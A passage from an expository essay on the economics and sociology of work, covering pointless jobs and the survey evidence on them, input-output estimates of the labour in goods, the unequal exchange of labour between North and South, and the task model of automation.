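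The firms may well use less labour, because they now spend the money on computing instead of analysts. But the regulator receives 90,000 studies instead of 900. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 15,000 hours instead of 150, unless the regulator automates the reading too. Total spending also depends on who has the software. If there are only two rivals and just one can cut its costs to a quarter, their total spending falls from £500,000 to £320,000, because the weaker rival competes less hard.

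Automation can enlarge contests in other ways. A machine that makes a market more profitable raises the value of a monopoly in it, and in the model spending rises in proportion to the prize. Cheaper tools may also let more rivals enter. People who lose jobs in production need other work, and if a society's rules reward lawsuits and lobbying better than useful services, some of them will move into those activities. Total hours can then stay high even though goods take less labour to make.

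Technology has both increased and reduced guard labour. Bowles and Jayadev describe the trip recorders that American haulage companies installed in their lorries in the 1980s. The recorders logged speed and idle time, but companies could read them only after the trip, so they didn't help dispatchers coordinate journeys. Drivers slowed down, and independent owner-drivers lost business to company fleets. The recorders let companies monitor drivers without putting a supervisor in the cab. They also saved fuel and reduced wear, so even a machine built purely for control had some productive effect.

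Over a longer period, Wallis and North found that mechanisation came with more transaction work. Large factories had to secure a steady flow of materials and sell a much larger output. Managers, clerks, salespeople and similar staff rose from about 13 per cent of manufacturing employment in 1910 to 30 per cent in 1970. Some of them were surely competing for the same customers, but others made it possible to run the factories, and the occupational figures don't separate the two groups.

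## How sociologists judge whether work is productive or useful

Economists separated productive from unproductive labour to explain growth or profit. Sociologists have used the distinction to draw boundaries between classes. More recently, they have asked whether people's jobs are of any use.

### Productive labour as a class boundary

In *Industrial and Pecuniary Employments* (1901), the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen divided work by what it acts on. Industrial employments shape and move things, while pecuniary employments deal with ownership, through buying, selling, lending and bargaining. An engineer who gets more freight over a mountain has an industrial job. A promoter who merges two railways and sells the shares has a pecuniary one, and may earn far more than the engineer even if the railways carry no extra freight. Veblen thought that working with machines trains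 people to think about cause and effect, while trading trains them to think about prices and property.

The Marxist sociologist Nicos Poulantzas made productive labour a formal class boundary in *Classes in Contemporary Capitalism* (1974). To belong to his working class, a wage earner had to do productive labour, which Poulantzas defined more narrowly than Marx, as labour that creates surplus value by making material goods. The work also had to be manual and involve no supervision of others. Wage earners who did not meet all of these conditions, such as shop assistants and technicians, belonged to a "new petty bourgeoisie".

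In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman accepted Marx's distinction as an account of how businesses make profits, but doubted that it still separated two groups of workers. In Marx's day, unproductive clerks were often close to their employers and fairly privileged. By the 1970s, banks, insurers and shops employed huge numbers of clerks in routine, closely supervised and low-paid jobs, much like those of factory workers.

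The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright calculated in 1976 that Poulantzas's rules left less than a fifth of economically active Americans in the working class and put about 70 per cent in the new petty bourgeoisie. He also pointed out that one job can include both productive and unproductive labour, as when a supermarket clerk puts tins on shelves (productive) and works at the till (unproductive).

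Wright's main objection was that a class boundary should separate people whose basic interests differ. The clerk wants better pay and less pressure whether stocking shelves or working the till, and the employer has the same reasons to resist in either case. A defender of Poulantzas could reply that the cashier's wage comes out of surplus value that productive workers create, so the cashier lives at their expense. But if the supermarket cut its cashiers' wages, the money would go to its owners, not to the people who make the tins. Wright's objection doesn't count against using the distinction between productive and unproductive labour to explain profit, but it is a good reason not to infer class loyalties from that distinction.

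### Graeber's thesis

The anthropologist David Graeber left the judgement to the people who do the work. In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, Graeber (2013) argued that technology had already made a fifteen-hour week possible, as Keynes predicted. Instead of reducing hours, he wrote, societies had created jobs that are "effectively, pointless", and many of the people in them secretly know it.

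He expanded the essay into a book, *Bullshit Jobs* (2018). It defines such a job as paid employment "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the employee can't justify it, though the employee has to pretend otherwise. This is different from a bad job. Graeber thought that cleaners often have hard, badly paid work that everybody needs, while a corporate lawyer may have comfortable, well-paid work that nobody would miss. He described five types:

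- Flunkies make somebody else look important, like a receptionist at a firm that gets no visitors.
- Goons act aggressively for an employer, and firms need them mainly because their rivals have them. Lobbyists and corporate lawyers are his examples.
- Duct tapers deal with the results of a fault that the organisation could simply fix.
- Box tickers produce the reports that let an organisation claim to be doing something it isn't.
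- Taskmasters supervise people who don't need it, or invent pointless work for them.

Graeber had to explain why a business trying to make money would pay people for useless work. His answer was "managerial feudalism", his name for how the economy has worked since the 1970s. As Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022) summarise it in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, automation frees workers from making things, while the wealthy come to depend more on finance. Finance appropriates income instead of producing it, so the wealthy gain little by investing in production. Like feudal lords, they spend part of this income on followers who maintain their power and prestige, and those followers acquire followers of their own. Young graduates take these jobs because they have student debt and can't afford to refuse.

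Goons are easy to reconcile with profit, because they overlap with the rivals in rent-seeking contests, whose work is worth paying for as long as the other side pays for it too. Flunkies and taskmasters are harder to reconcile, since that requires managers to be able to spend the firm's money on their own standing without losing out to leaner competitors. This is plausible for a monopoly or a firm with easy profits, but less so for a supermarket chain in a price war.

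The thesis matters for working hours only if many jobs are useless. If 37 per cent were useless and the people in them shared the remaining work equally with everyone else, a forty-hour week could fall to about 25 hours, compared with 38 hours if only 5 per cent were useless. Both figures assume that all jobs have the same hours and that anyone can do any job.

### What workers answer

Graeber took the figure of 37 per cent from a 2015 British poll, reported in YouGov's *More than a third of British workers say their job is making*. That share of workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, while 50 per cent said it did and 13 per cent were unsure. Workplace Insight's *A third of British workers believe their jobs have no meaning* gives the sample as just over 900. An American poll, reported in YouGov's *24% of American workers say that their job does not make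 a meaningful contribution*, had only 480 respondents, according to Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless*.

Graeber thought the true share was higher, because some useful jobs exist only to support useless ones. If 37 per cent of the other 63 per cent of jobs do so, the total comes to about 60 per cent. Soffia and colleagues object that he can't trust workers to judge their own jobs and then add jobs whose holders consider them useful. A cleaner in a lobbying firm's office, for example, may rightly feel that she does useful work, yet nobody would need that office cleaned if the firm closed. Counting such jobs means tracing what each industry supplies to the others, which an opinion poll can't do.

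Academic researchers have since used larger surveys. Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, drew on an international survey that reached more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries in 2015. Soffia and colleagues used interviews in the homes of almost 30,000 employees across the European Union in the same year. The sociologist Simon Walo analysed an online survey of 1,811 working Americans, also from 2015, as Dolan (2023), in *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory*, describes. For Britain there are two newer sources, a poll of 5,889 workers in YouGov's *Overall, one third of Britons say their job is not making a* (2024) meaningful contribution, and a survey of 5,465 workers by Zhou, Davies and colleagues, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*

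| Survey | Place and year | What workers judged | Answer counted as useless | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Britain, 2015 | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | It does not | 37% |
| YouGov | Britain, 2024 | The same | It does not | 33% |
| Walo, as reported by Dolan | US, 2015 | How often they feel they do useful work and have a positive impact on community and society | Rarely or never | 19% |
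| Dur and van Lent | 37 countries, 2015 | "My job is useful to society" | Disagree | 8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | UK, 2023–24 | How often they feel they do useful work | Rarely or never | 5% |
| Soffia and colleagues | EU, 2015 | How often they feel they do useful work | Rarely or never | 4.8% |

Most of the spread can't be due to differences between countries, because the figures for Britain alone vary nearly as much. For 2015, the British figure is 37 per cent in the poll and 10 per cent in the international survey, and the figure for Britain and Ireland together is 5.6 per cent in the European survey. For 2024, the British figure is 33 per cent on one question and 5 per cent on another.

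Survey questions set different standards depending on their wording. A hairdresser may be sure that customers leave happier but still hesitate to say the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world. The question about useful work is closer to Graeber's definition, since his label doesn't apply to a job that meets somebody's demand or improves somebody's life. Wording matters even within the European survey. The Dutch researcher Fabian Dekker counted workers who doubted the importance of their work and found 9 per cent in Britain.

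The results also depend on which answers people could choose. The British polls offered only "yes", "no" and "don't know". In the international survey, another 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that their job was useful to society, and adding them would raise the 8 per cent to 25. The European figure counts people who answered "sometimes" as having useful jobs, though they may have a good deal of pointless work. People may also be more reluctant to call their job useless to an interviewer in their living room than on a website, which would lower the European figure relative to the polls.

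The low figures are better evidence of how many jobs meet Graeber's definition, because a job has to be almost wholly pointless to meet it. They are much weaker evidence of how many hours of work are pointless. If every employee spent one day of a five-day week on reports that nobody reads, a fifth of all work would be useless, but there could still be no useless jobs.

Researchers have only begun to study single tasks. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 mostly computer-based tasks from their own occupations on five statements drawn from Graeber, such as "The task feels pointless". One nurse found interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' details and vital signs less so. A one-standard-deviation increase in a task's pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point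 increase, on a five-point scale, in workers' desire to hand it to AI.

The researchers didn't ask how long each task takes, so their results can't be turned into a share of hours. They also warn that a task which feels pointless may still serve a purpose. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents were among the tasks that scored high. The nurse's dull record may stop the night shift from giving a drug twice.

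### Is the share rising?

Graeber wrote that useless jobs had been "increasing rapidly in recent years", and his thesis that pointless work absorbs the labour freed by technology depends on something like this increase. None of the series shows one. In the European survey the share fell from 7.2 per cent in 2005 (1,541 of 21,536 employees) to 5.5 per cent in 2010 and 4.8 per cent in 2015. On Dur and van Lent's corrected figures, the international share was 12 per cent in 1989, 10 per cent in both 1997 and 2005, and 8 per cent in 2015. Different countries took part each time, but after adjusting for this the 2015 share is still a little below that of 1989. The share in the British polls fell from 37 to 33 per cent, only slightly more than chance could produce with samples of those sizes.

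Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, the latest wave, reports that more than 80 per cent of workers in the EU find their work useful. This is consistent with the earlier evidence but not conclusive. The remaining workers presumably include people who answered "sometimes", so their share isn't comparable with the 4.8 per cent.

This is strong evidence against a rapid recent rise in pointless work. It can't rule out that pointless work spread between 1930 and the 1980s, when the shorter week Keynes predicted was failing to arrive, because nobody was asking these questions then. People may also have come to expect less of their jobs, in which case the reported share could fall even if the work stayed as pointless as before.

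### Bad managers or useless occupations?

The European data contradict Graeber's prediction that useless jobs would cluster in finance, law, marketing and administration. Only 1.3 per cent of legal, social and cultural professionals and 1.9 per cent of business and administration professionals rarely or never felt useful. The shares were much higher among cleaners and helpers (8.1 per cent), refuse workers and others in elementary jobs (9.7 per cent), and labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport (15.2 per cent). Student debt didn't have the effect he predicted either. Among British workers under thirty, 14.6 per cent of non-graduates felt useless, twice the share among graduates.

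Soffia and colleagues therefore propose that the feeling of doing useless work comes from alienation, Marx's term for work that frustrates people's abilities instead of developing them. Of about sixty job features, respect from the immediate boss correlated most strongly with feeling useful (0.32), followed by being able to apply one's own ideas. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain, where 44 per cent of workers with the most supportive managers always felt they did useful work, compared with 19 per cent of those with the least supportive. Pay made little difference, and the best-paid third were slightly less likely than the worst-paid third to feel that way.

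A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in answers, and its cause is uncertain. A bad boss may make useful work feel pointless, but an unhappy worker may also rate both the boss and the job harshly. To avoid this problem, Dur and van Lent used outside ratings of factory management in fourteen countries, and found no link with the share of useless jobs in manufacturing. But fourteen national averages may miss a link, since every country has both good and bad bosses.

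Walo's study provides the best support for Graeber. In the raw American data, the workers most likely to consider their jobs socially useless were those who drive vehicles and move goods, at 31.7 per cent, though Graeber considered such work useful. When Walo compared workers with similar routine, autonomy and quality of management, however, those in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to consider their jobs socially useless, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. Managers and office staff were also more likely to think so, but by a smaller margin.

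Adjusting for working conditions can reverse a ranking of occupations because office workers usually have better conditions. In a hypothetical example, 12 per cent of clerks with good conditions and 28 per cent of those with bad conditions feel useless, compared with 6 and 22 per cent of drivers. Clerks are more likely than drivers to feel useless under the same conditions. But if 80 per cent of clerks and only 20 per cent of drivers have good conditions, 15 per cent of clerks and 19 per cent of drivers feel useless overall. The European ranking of occupations and Walo's adjusted results can therefore both be right, and both conditions and occupation appear to matter.

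Other findings also suggest that occupation matters. Dur and van Lent found that high shares of finance managers and marketing professionals considered their jobs socially useless, as did high shares of assemblers and machine operators. The share was 11 per cent in business and 3 per cent in the public sector. In the 2024 British poll, 53 per cent of workers in financial services denied making a meaningful contribution, which fits Graeber's thesis, but so did 53 per cent in retail, which does not. The share in medical and health services was 13 per cent.

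Workers' own judgements are unreliable evidence of how much work a society could do without, because they can err in both directions. An assembler who fits the same bracket all day without seeing the ambulance it goes into may think the job useless, while a salesman who sells worthless insurance may believe that he protects families. Feeling useless still matters for the people concerned. In Britain, workers who felt their jobs were useless scored 49 on a well-being scale of 0 to 100, against 64.5 for everyone else.

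### Essential workers in the pandemic

As Covid-19 spread in the spring of 2020 and governments closed schools and businesses, they had to judge for themselves which work was essential, and they drew up lists of essential or key workers. The British list of 19 March 2020 set out whose children could still go to school. It covered health and care staff, teachers, police, and workers in food shops, transport and utilities, but also essential bank staff and journalists in public service broadcasting.

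Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that 10.6 million people, 33 per cent of the workforce, worked in key occupations and industries in 2019. The International Labour Organization, in *The Value of Essential Work* (2023), put key workers at 52 per cent of the workforce across 90 countries, but at 34 per cent in rich ones. Much of the gap comes from farming, which counts as key work and employs a far larger share of workers in poor countries.

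The lists also reflected law and politics. The American federal list was only advice, and states made their own decisions. Pennsylvania closed its state-run liquor stores, while New York let private ones stay open. The federal government added gun shops to its list within ten days of publishing it.

The officials often disagreed with workers about whether their work was useful. Refuse collectors, cleaners, lorry drivers and supermarket staff were on many of the lists, although people in these jobs are among the most likely to doubt that their work is useful. The British list also included bank staff, even though half the workers in banking think their work makes no meaningful contribution.

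The list did not show that the other two-thirds of British workers were unnecessary. Many of them kept working from home, because people whose jobs were left off the list lost a school place for their children but were still allowed to work. The list also did not show that hospitals and supermarkets needed everyone they employed, since it covered whole groups of staff rather than the minimum needed to keep the service going.

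Which work seems essential depends most on the length of time considered. A town with 10,000 boilers that each last twenty years needs 500 new ones a year, or about ten a week. If the boiler factory closes for six weeks, a warehouse with sixty boilers can cover the gap, and only the people who repair and install boilers seem essential. If the factory stays closed for five years, 2,500 homes will need a boiler that nobody has made. Teachers, dentists, road builders and medical researchers are like the factory's workers, because others can rely on their past work for a while.

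## How much labour a fixed basket of goods takes

Economists use labour content to work out how many hours of work the essentials take, which a list of essential jobs can't show. Labour content is the labour needed to make one unit of a product with current methods, including the labour that goes into its inputs. Economists calculate it from input-output tables, using a framework that Wassily Leontief set out in 1941.

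### The hours in a loaf

Suppose an economy makes only tools and bread. Each new tool takes 5.4 hours of direct labour and uses up a tenth of an existing tool. If *t* is the labour content of a tool, then *t* = 5.4 + 0.1*t*, so a tool contains 6 hours of labour. A loaf takes 2 hours of baking and uses up 0.2 of a tool, so it contains 2 + (0.2 × 6) = 3.2 hours.

A real economy has hundreds of industries that buy from one another, so economists have to solve all these equations together. They write the direct hours per unit of each product as a row of numbers, *l*, and the labour contents as another row, λ. A square table, A, shows how much of each product goes into one unit of every product. The labour content of a product is its direct labour plus the labour content of its inputs:

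λ = l + λA

This rearranges to:

λ = l(I − A)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1 in ordinary arithmetic. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. It gives the total amount of each product the economy must make to deliver one unit of a given product to its final user. To deliver one loaf, for example, this economy must make 0.222 of a tool. The baker uses 0.2, and the rest replaces wear on the toolmakers' own tools. Making that much of a tool takes 0.222 × 5.4 = 1.2 hours and the baking takes 2, which again makes 3.2 hours.

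Suppose a new method cuts the baking to 1 hour but uses up 0.3 of a tool. The loaf then contains 1 + (0.3 × 6) = 2.8 hours. Direct labour has halved, but total labour has fallen by only an eighth, because toolmakers now do part of the work that bakers used to do. If the method used up 0.4 of a tool, the loaf would contain 3.4 hours, more than before.

Businesses usually have a reason not to adopt a method like that. In *The sources of profitability*, Flaschel, Fröhlich and Veneziani (2011) present a theorem that, under mild conditions, a profitable change which uses more capital and less direct labour always lowers total labour content. For example, if everybody earns £10 an hour, a tool that takes 6 hours of labour in total to make must sell for at least £60 to cover wages. Saving an hour of baking saves £10, which buys at most a sixth of a tool, or one hour of the labour that went into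 it. Any method that saves the bakery money therefore saves labour overall. But this reasoning assumes equal wages, and it can fail when the toolmakers live in a poorer country.

Official tables record goods in pounds or dollars rather than physical units such as loaves, so in practice the calculation gives hours of labour per pound spent. Hagiwara (2017) shows in *Labour Value and Exploitation in the Global Economy* that this figure depends on prices as well as production methods. If a loaf that takes 3.2 hours of labour sells for £4, the figure is 0.8 hours per pound. If the price doubles, the figure falls to 0.4, even though the loaf takes the same labour to make. Comparisons over time therefore need prices adjusted for inflation.

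Machines complicate the calculation too, because ordinary tables count the flour a bakery buys as an input but treat a new oven as investment. Unless researchers add the oven's yearly depreciation to the bakery's inputs, they miss the hours spent building it.

### Farm labour since 1820

Wheat is a good test of how far the labour needed for the same product has fallen, because a bushel grown in 1820 is much like one grown a century later. Olmstead's *Agriculture*, a chapter of a statistical history of the United States, gives the hours of work needed at three dates for an acre yielding twenty bushels. Dividing by twenty gives the time per bushel.

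| Year | Main equipment | Hours per acre | Minutes per bushel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | Walking plough, sickle, flail | 50–60 | 150–180 |
| 1890 | Gang plough, binder, thresher, horses | 8–10 | 24–30 |
| 1930 | Tractor, combine, trucks | 3–4 | 9–12 |

Direct labour per bushel fell by about 94 per cent in 110 years. Farming's share of the American workforce fell from 72 per cent in 1820 to 2.4 per cent in 2000. Parker and Klein's *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10* (1966) attributes the nineteenth-century productivity gains largely to westward expansion as well as technology.

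The decline continued after the Second World War. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States* reports that farm output grew by 210 per cent between 1948 and 2023, while labour fell by 76 per cent. Farms also bought 109 per cent more seed, fuel, chemicals, services and other inputs. Each unit of output therefore took about 92 per cent less labour and about a third less of these purchased inputs, whereas the bakery saved labour by using more tools per loaf.

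The 76 per cent figure adjusts for farm workers' better education by counting an hour worked by a more educated person as more than one hour. Unadjusted hours fell further, by 83 per cent between 1948 and 2019, while the quality of labour rose by 53 per cent, according to WLJ, a livestock newspaper that cites the same agency. NewsDakota gives the agency's estimate that output per hour grew 17 times between 1948 and 2017. Unadjusted hours are the better measure of how much time farming takes, although they leave out the extra years farmers now spend at school.

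These figures exclude the people who make tractors and fertiliser. Hueth, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Agricultural Supply Chain*, used input-output tables to trace them. In 2017 the industries that supply American farms, together with their own suppliers, accounted for 1.56 million American jobs. That was 1.28 per cent of private-sector jobs, compared with 0.88 per cent in farming, fishing and forestry. There were therefore about 1.45 supplier jobs for each job in those three sectors. The ratio may be too high, because Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, counts 2.6 million on-farm jobs in 2022, well over twice as many as the 0.88 per cent implies.

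Even at the higher ratio, total labour per unit of farm output would have fallen by about 86 per cent. If farm labour per unit has fallen to a seventeenth and each hour of it now needs another 1.45 hours elsewhere, the total is 2.45 ÷ 17, or 14 per cent, of its old level. That is the result even on the unrealistic assumption that farms in 1948 bought nothing from anybody, so that all the suppliers' labour is new. The calculation treats all jobs as having equal hours and leaves out the foreign labour in imported inputs, but imports made up only 8 per cent of the suppliers' output by value.

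The work of getting food to people's plates has shrunk less. In *Measuring Labor Productivity*, Howe, Schluter and Handy (1976) counted all the labour used to supply Americans' food, from farms to shops and restaurants, except the labour of making new machinery. It took about 12 million workers in both 1958 and 1970, while the amount of food, valued at constant prices, grew by about 35 per cent. Labour per unit of food therefore fell by about 28 per cent in twelve years. Farming's share of these workers fell from 30 to 20 per cent, while the share in wholesale and retail trade rose from 33 to 40 per cent.

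### Manufactures and services

A fixed basket of manufactured goods is harder to follow, because few of them stay the same for long. Nobody makes a 1950 car today, so we can't compare the hours it took then with the hours it would take now. Flaschel, Franke and Veneziani (2013), in *Labour productivity and the law of decreasing labour content*, accept that labour content tends to fall throughout a capitalist economy and use German data as an illustration. They consider labour content a better measure of productivity than conventional measures, which depend on sums of money.

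In a whole economy without foreign trade, the average labour content of final output is total hours worked divided by output, because every hour of work on an input ends up in some final product. American output per hour outside farming has risen 5.6-fold since 1947, which implies roughly 82 per cent fewer hours per unit. This is a rough average over a changing mix of goods and services, and the United States does trade, but it suggests that the fall outside farming was also large, though smaller than on farms.

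Services generally take more direct labour per dollar spent than goods do. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, $1 million of demand supports about two direct jobs in factories that make durable goods and about ten in retail. The gap in total labour is smaller, because factories buy much more from other industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* is meant to count, for every American industry, the jobs in the industry itself and at its suppliers, but the bureau removed the tables in February 2026 after finding errors in the underlying data.

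In the food study's figures, which include indirect labour, output per worker rose by about 44 per cent between 1958 and 1970 for food bought to eat at home, but by only 19 per cent for meals out. Both gained from wheat that took less labour to produce, but the work of cooks and waiters changed less.

### Work done in other countries

A rich country's figures can show a saving of labour even when the total labour in a product has risen. Suppose the bakery imports its tools from a country where people earn £1 an hour. A tool still contains 6 hours of labour, but it might sell for £10. A new method now saves money if it cuts an hour of baking, worth £10, and uses up an extra half a tool, worth £5. Direct labour falls from 2 hours to 1, while the loaf's total labour content rises from 3.2 to 5.2 hours.

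Statisticians partly avoid this error when they measure output per hour with value added, because they subtract the cost of imported tools. But they subtract £10 for each tool and not the six hours of work in it. A national input-output table has the same gap, since it doesn't show how foreigners make the imports. According to Hagiwara, the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio dealt with this in 1958 by assuming that a pound's worth of imports contains as much labour as a pound's worth of the exports that pay for it. That gives the labour a country performs to obtain its imports. To find out how long the people who made the imports worked, researchers need tables that link the industries of different countries.

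Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour (2024), in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, used such a set of tables, covering 44 countries and five wider regions from 1995 to 2021. They took the hours of work per unit of output for each industry in each place, then used the Leontief inverse to trace how much of that output went, directly or through other industries, into what people in each country finally consumed. They grouped the results into a global North, close to the International Monetary Fund's list of advanced economies, and a global South made up of everywhere else.

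| 2021 | Billion hours |
|---|---|
| Work by people in the North | 971 |
| Southern labour in Northern imports | 906 |
| Northern labour in exports to the South | 80 |
| Net labour from the South (906 − 80) | 826 |
| Labour behind Northern consumption (971 + 826) | 1,797 |

Net labour from the South therefore made up 46 per cent of the labour behind Northern consumption. It added 85 per cent to the hours Northerners worked themselves, which is why Hickel and colleagues say it roughly doubles the labour available to the North. This is about 1,500 hours for each of the North's 549 million workers, on top of the 1,770 hours they worked on average. The North was a net importer of labour at every skill level and in every broad sector, including services, so the pattern doesn't come from trading skilled work for unskilled work.

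These figures show how much foreign labour rich countries use, not how much of their past saving of labour was really work moved abroad. Net imports of labour were already large in 1995, peaked in 2005, fell for ten years and then rose again. Throughout, the North consumed roughly twice as much labour as it performed. Relocation since 1995 therefore can't account for much of the growth in Northern output per hour, although earlier relocation may have mattered. Relocation also can't explain the record for wheat, which covers grain grown in the United States.

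Over the same years, the average Northern worker's annual hours fell by 7 per cent, but the number of workers rose by a third, so total hours worked in the North rose by 24 per cent. If the North continued to consume about twice as much labour as it performed, its consumption took more hours of work in 2021 than in 1995. People consumed more units, although better methods reduced the hours needed to produce each one.

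### Adding up hours with different productivity

If a farmer with a hoe needs ten hours to grow what a farmer with a tractor grows in one, a country with tractors that imports the first farmer's crop imports ten hours of labour, but could grow the same crop in one. The 826 billion hours are the hours people actually worked. They equal the extra work the North would have to do without this trade only if Northerners took as long to make the same goods.

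If Northern workers needed a third of the time Southern workers take, they could make the imports from the South in 302 billion hours. They would no longer have to spend 80 billion hours on exports, so their work would rise by 222 billion hours, or 23 per cent instead of 85. The one-third is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true ratio for the whole of this trade.

Hickel and colleagues accept that productivity may explain some of the imbalance, but argue that it can't explain most. They reject the usual comparisons of output per worker because these value output at market prices. If a buyer forces a Bangladeshi factory to accept less for each shirt, the factory's measured productivity falls even though it makes just as many shirts. They also argue that Southern export industries mostly use modern techniques, and that companies move production abroad because wages there are lower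 per shirt as well as per hour. Some imports, such as coffee, have no Northern counterpart to compare them with.

The point about prices is good, but the point about modern techniques casts doubt on their own total of 906 billion hours. The calculation assigns the same average hours per unit of money to all output from an industry in a given country or region. If exporters use better methods than the small workshops and farms that supply the local market, their goods probably take fewer hours to make than the average, and the total is too high. The tables also rely partly on projections for the years after 2011.

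Other researchers don't add hours up one for one. Hagiwara keeps each country's labour separate and shows that comparing labour across countries requires a conversion rate, which economists have to choose. In *Value capture and value production in the world economy*, Rotta (2025) weights labour by pay, so someone who earns twice the world average counts as two workers. He finds that rich countries gain labour from poor ones only if he classes activities such as finance and trade as unproductive in the Marxian sense. If all activities count as productive, the results contradict the theory of unequal exchange.

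In a rough calculation from the figures of Hickel and colleagues, weighting hours by wages makes the South the net importer of labour. Southern wages averaged €1.62 an hour and Northern wages €24.95, so the 906 billion hours going north come to about €1.5 trillion and the 80 billion going south to about €2 trillion. But this weighting treats a low wage as evidence that an hour contributes little, and Hickel and colleagues find that Southern workers earn 87 to 95 per cent less than Northern workers at the same broad skill level. An hour of work takes the same time whatever it pays, so unweighted hours are the right measure of how long people work to supply the North. Neither method measures how long Northerners would need to supply themselves, which depends on physical output per hour.

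### The hours behind a standard of living

Researchers can also use the same tables to estimate how much work a given way of life requires. McElroy and O'Neill (2025), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, calculated the paid labour needed for three levels of consumption in Britain, using data for 2012. They included work done anywhere in the world and divided it among Britain's working-age population, assuming that people work for 80 per cent of their working-age years and take 5.6 weeks of holiday a year.

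| Standard of living | Paid hours per working week |
|---|---|
| "Decent living", bare necessities only | 18 |
| "Good life", the minimum that British residents consider acceptable | 46 |
| Actual British consumption | 65 |

British people don't work 65 hours a week. More than half of the labour behind their consumption comes from other countries.

McElroy and O'Neill conclude that the basket behind the eighteen-hour week fails to cover essential needs, though the figure looks close to what Keynes predicted. The basket has no childcare, universities or public safety, and every household, however large, lives in a home the size of a one-bedroom flat. It also leaves out investment, so nobody replaces buildings and machines as they wear out, and even this standard of living couldn't last. The "good life" basket includes these things and takes 46 hours, 29 per cent fewer than actual consumption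 takes.

Past standards of living appear to need far less work. At today's output per hour, about seven hours of average American labour outside farming produce as much as forty did in 1947. The British estimate of 46 hours is so much higher partly because it includes all the time that farm labourers in poor countries spend on crops for British shops, however basic their tools, whereas the American figure compares American workers only with earlier American workers. If those farm labourers had better equipment, the same British basket would take fewer hours.

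McElroy and O'Neill hold methods and supply chains fixed, so their 46 hours are the labour needed with 2012 methods, not the minimum a good life requires. They also assume that halving spending on a category halves the labour in it. That may be wrong if people buy cheaper versions of the same things, because a £5 shirt can take as long to sew as a £50 one. They count only paid work, so all three estimates leave out the hours people spend cooking, cleaning and looking after their own children.

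## How automation removes tasks and how new ones arise

Wheat and cloth take far less labour to produce than they once did, but employers have kept finding other uses for people's time. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) reports that hours worked in nineteen rich countries grew by between 1.35 and 1.7 per cent a year in every decade from the 1970s to the 2000s. Economists now usually use the task model to explain how machines can remove work in one place while total hours keep growing.

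### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, and the firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. If a person earns *W* an hour and completes γ units of a task in that time, each unit costs *W* ÷ γ. A packer who earns £20 an hour and fills 40 boxes costs 50p a box. A machine that costs £30 an hour and fills 100 boxes costs 30p a box, so the firm uses the machine. If the packer's wage fell below £12 an hour, the packer would be cheaper.

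The model then lines the tasks up, from those in which machines have the greatest advantage to those in which people do. The line has a length of 1 and runs from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do everything up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version firms spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income equals the length of line that people cover. If *L* is hours worked and *Y* is the value of output, the wage bill is:

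W × L = (N − I) × Y

At a given wage, hours therefore change in roughly this way:

% change in L ≈ % change in Y + % change in (N − I)

Automation moves *I* up, which reduces the share of tasks that people do (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises *Y* and so the demand for labour in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). When new tasks appear that people do better than machines, *N* moves up and people's share of tasks rises again (the reinstatement effect).

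Suppose there are 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. Machines take over six of those 60, for a third less than people cost. That saves about 2 per cent of all costs, and output rises by 2 per cent. Later, six new tasks for people replace six old ones that machines were doing.

| Stage | Tasks people do | Output | Wage bill | Hours at £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | £1,000,000 | £600,000 | 30,000 |
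| Machines take over six tasks | 54 | £1,020,000 | £550,800 | 27,540 |
| Six new tasks appear | 60 | £1,020,000 | £612,000 | 30,600 |

Without any new tasks, output would have had to rise by 11 per cent, rather than 2, to make up for the six lost ones. Labour demand therefore falls most when machines are just cheap enough to replace people but save so little that output hardly grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

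Displacement can be very fast in a single occupation. Between 1920 and 1940 the American telephone monopoly AT&T installed mechanical switching in one city after another. In each city the number of telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade, according to research cited by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*

The equations do not guarantee that new tasks will arrive in time, or at all. Acemoglu and Restrepo's fuller model includes a self-correcting force. Displacement makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which gives firms a reason to invent tasks that use labour. The British economist Daniel Susskind has built a model without that force, in which machines keep taking over tasks until labour's share of income approaches zero. Which model fits better depends on how often new tasks have appeared.

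Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred both effects in the United States from labour's share of income in each industry. After allowing for changes in wages and in the cost of machines, they counted a falling share as displacement and a rising one as reinstatement. From 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered labour demand, which they measure by the wage bill, by about 0.48 per cent a year, and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 per cent a year, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement slowed to 0.35 per cent. Productivity also grew more slowly, so rising output offset less of the loss. But the method counts any such fall in labour's share as displacement, even if weaker unions or the relocation of factory work abroad caused it, so it may overstate the effect of machines.

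### When cheaper products mean more jobs

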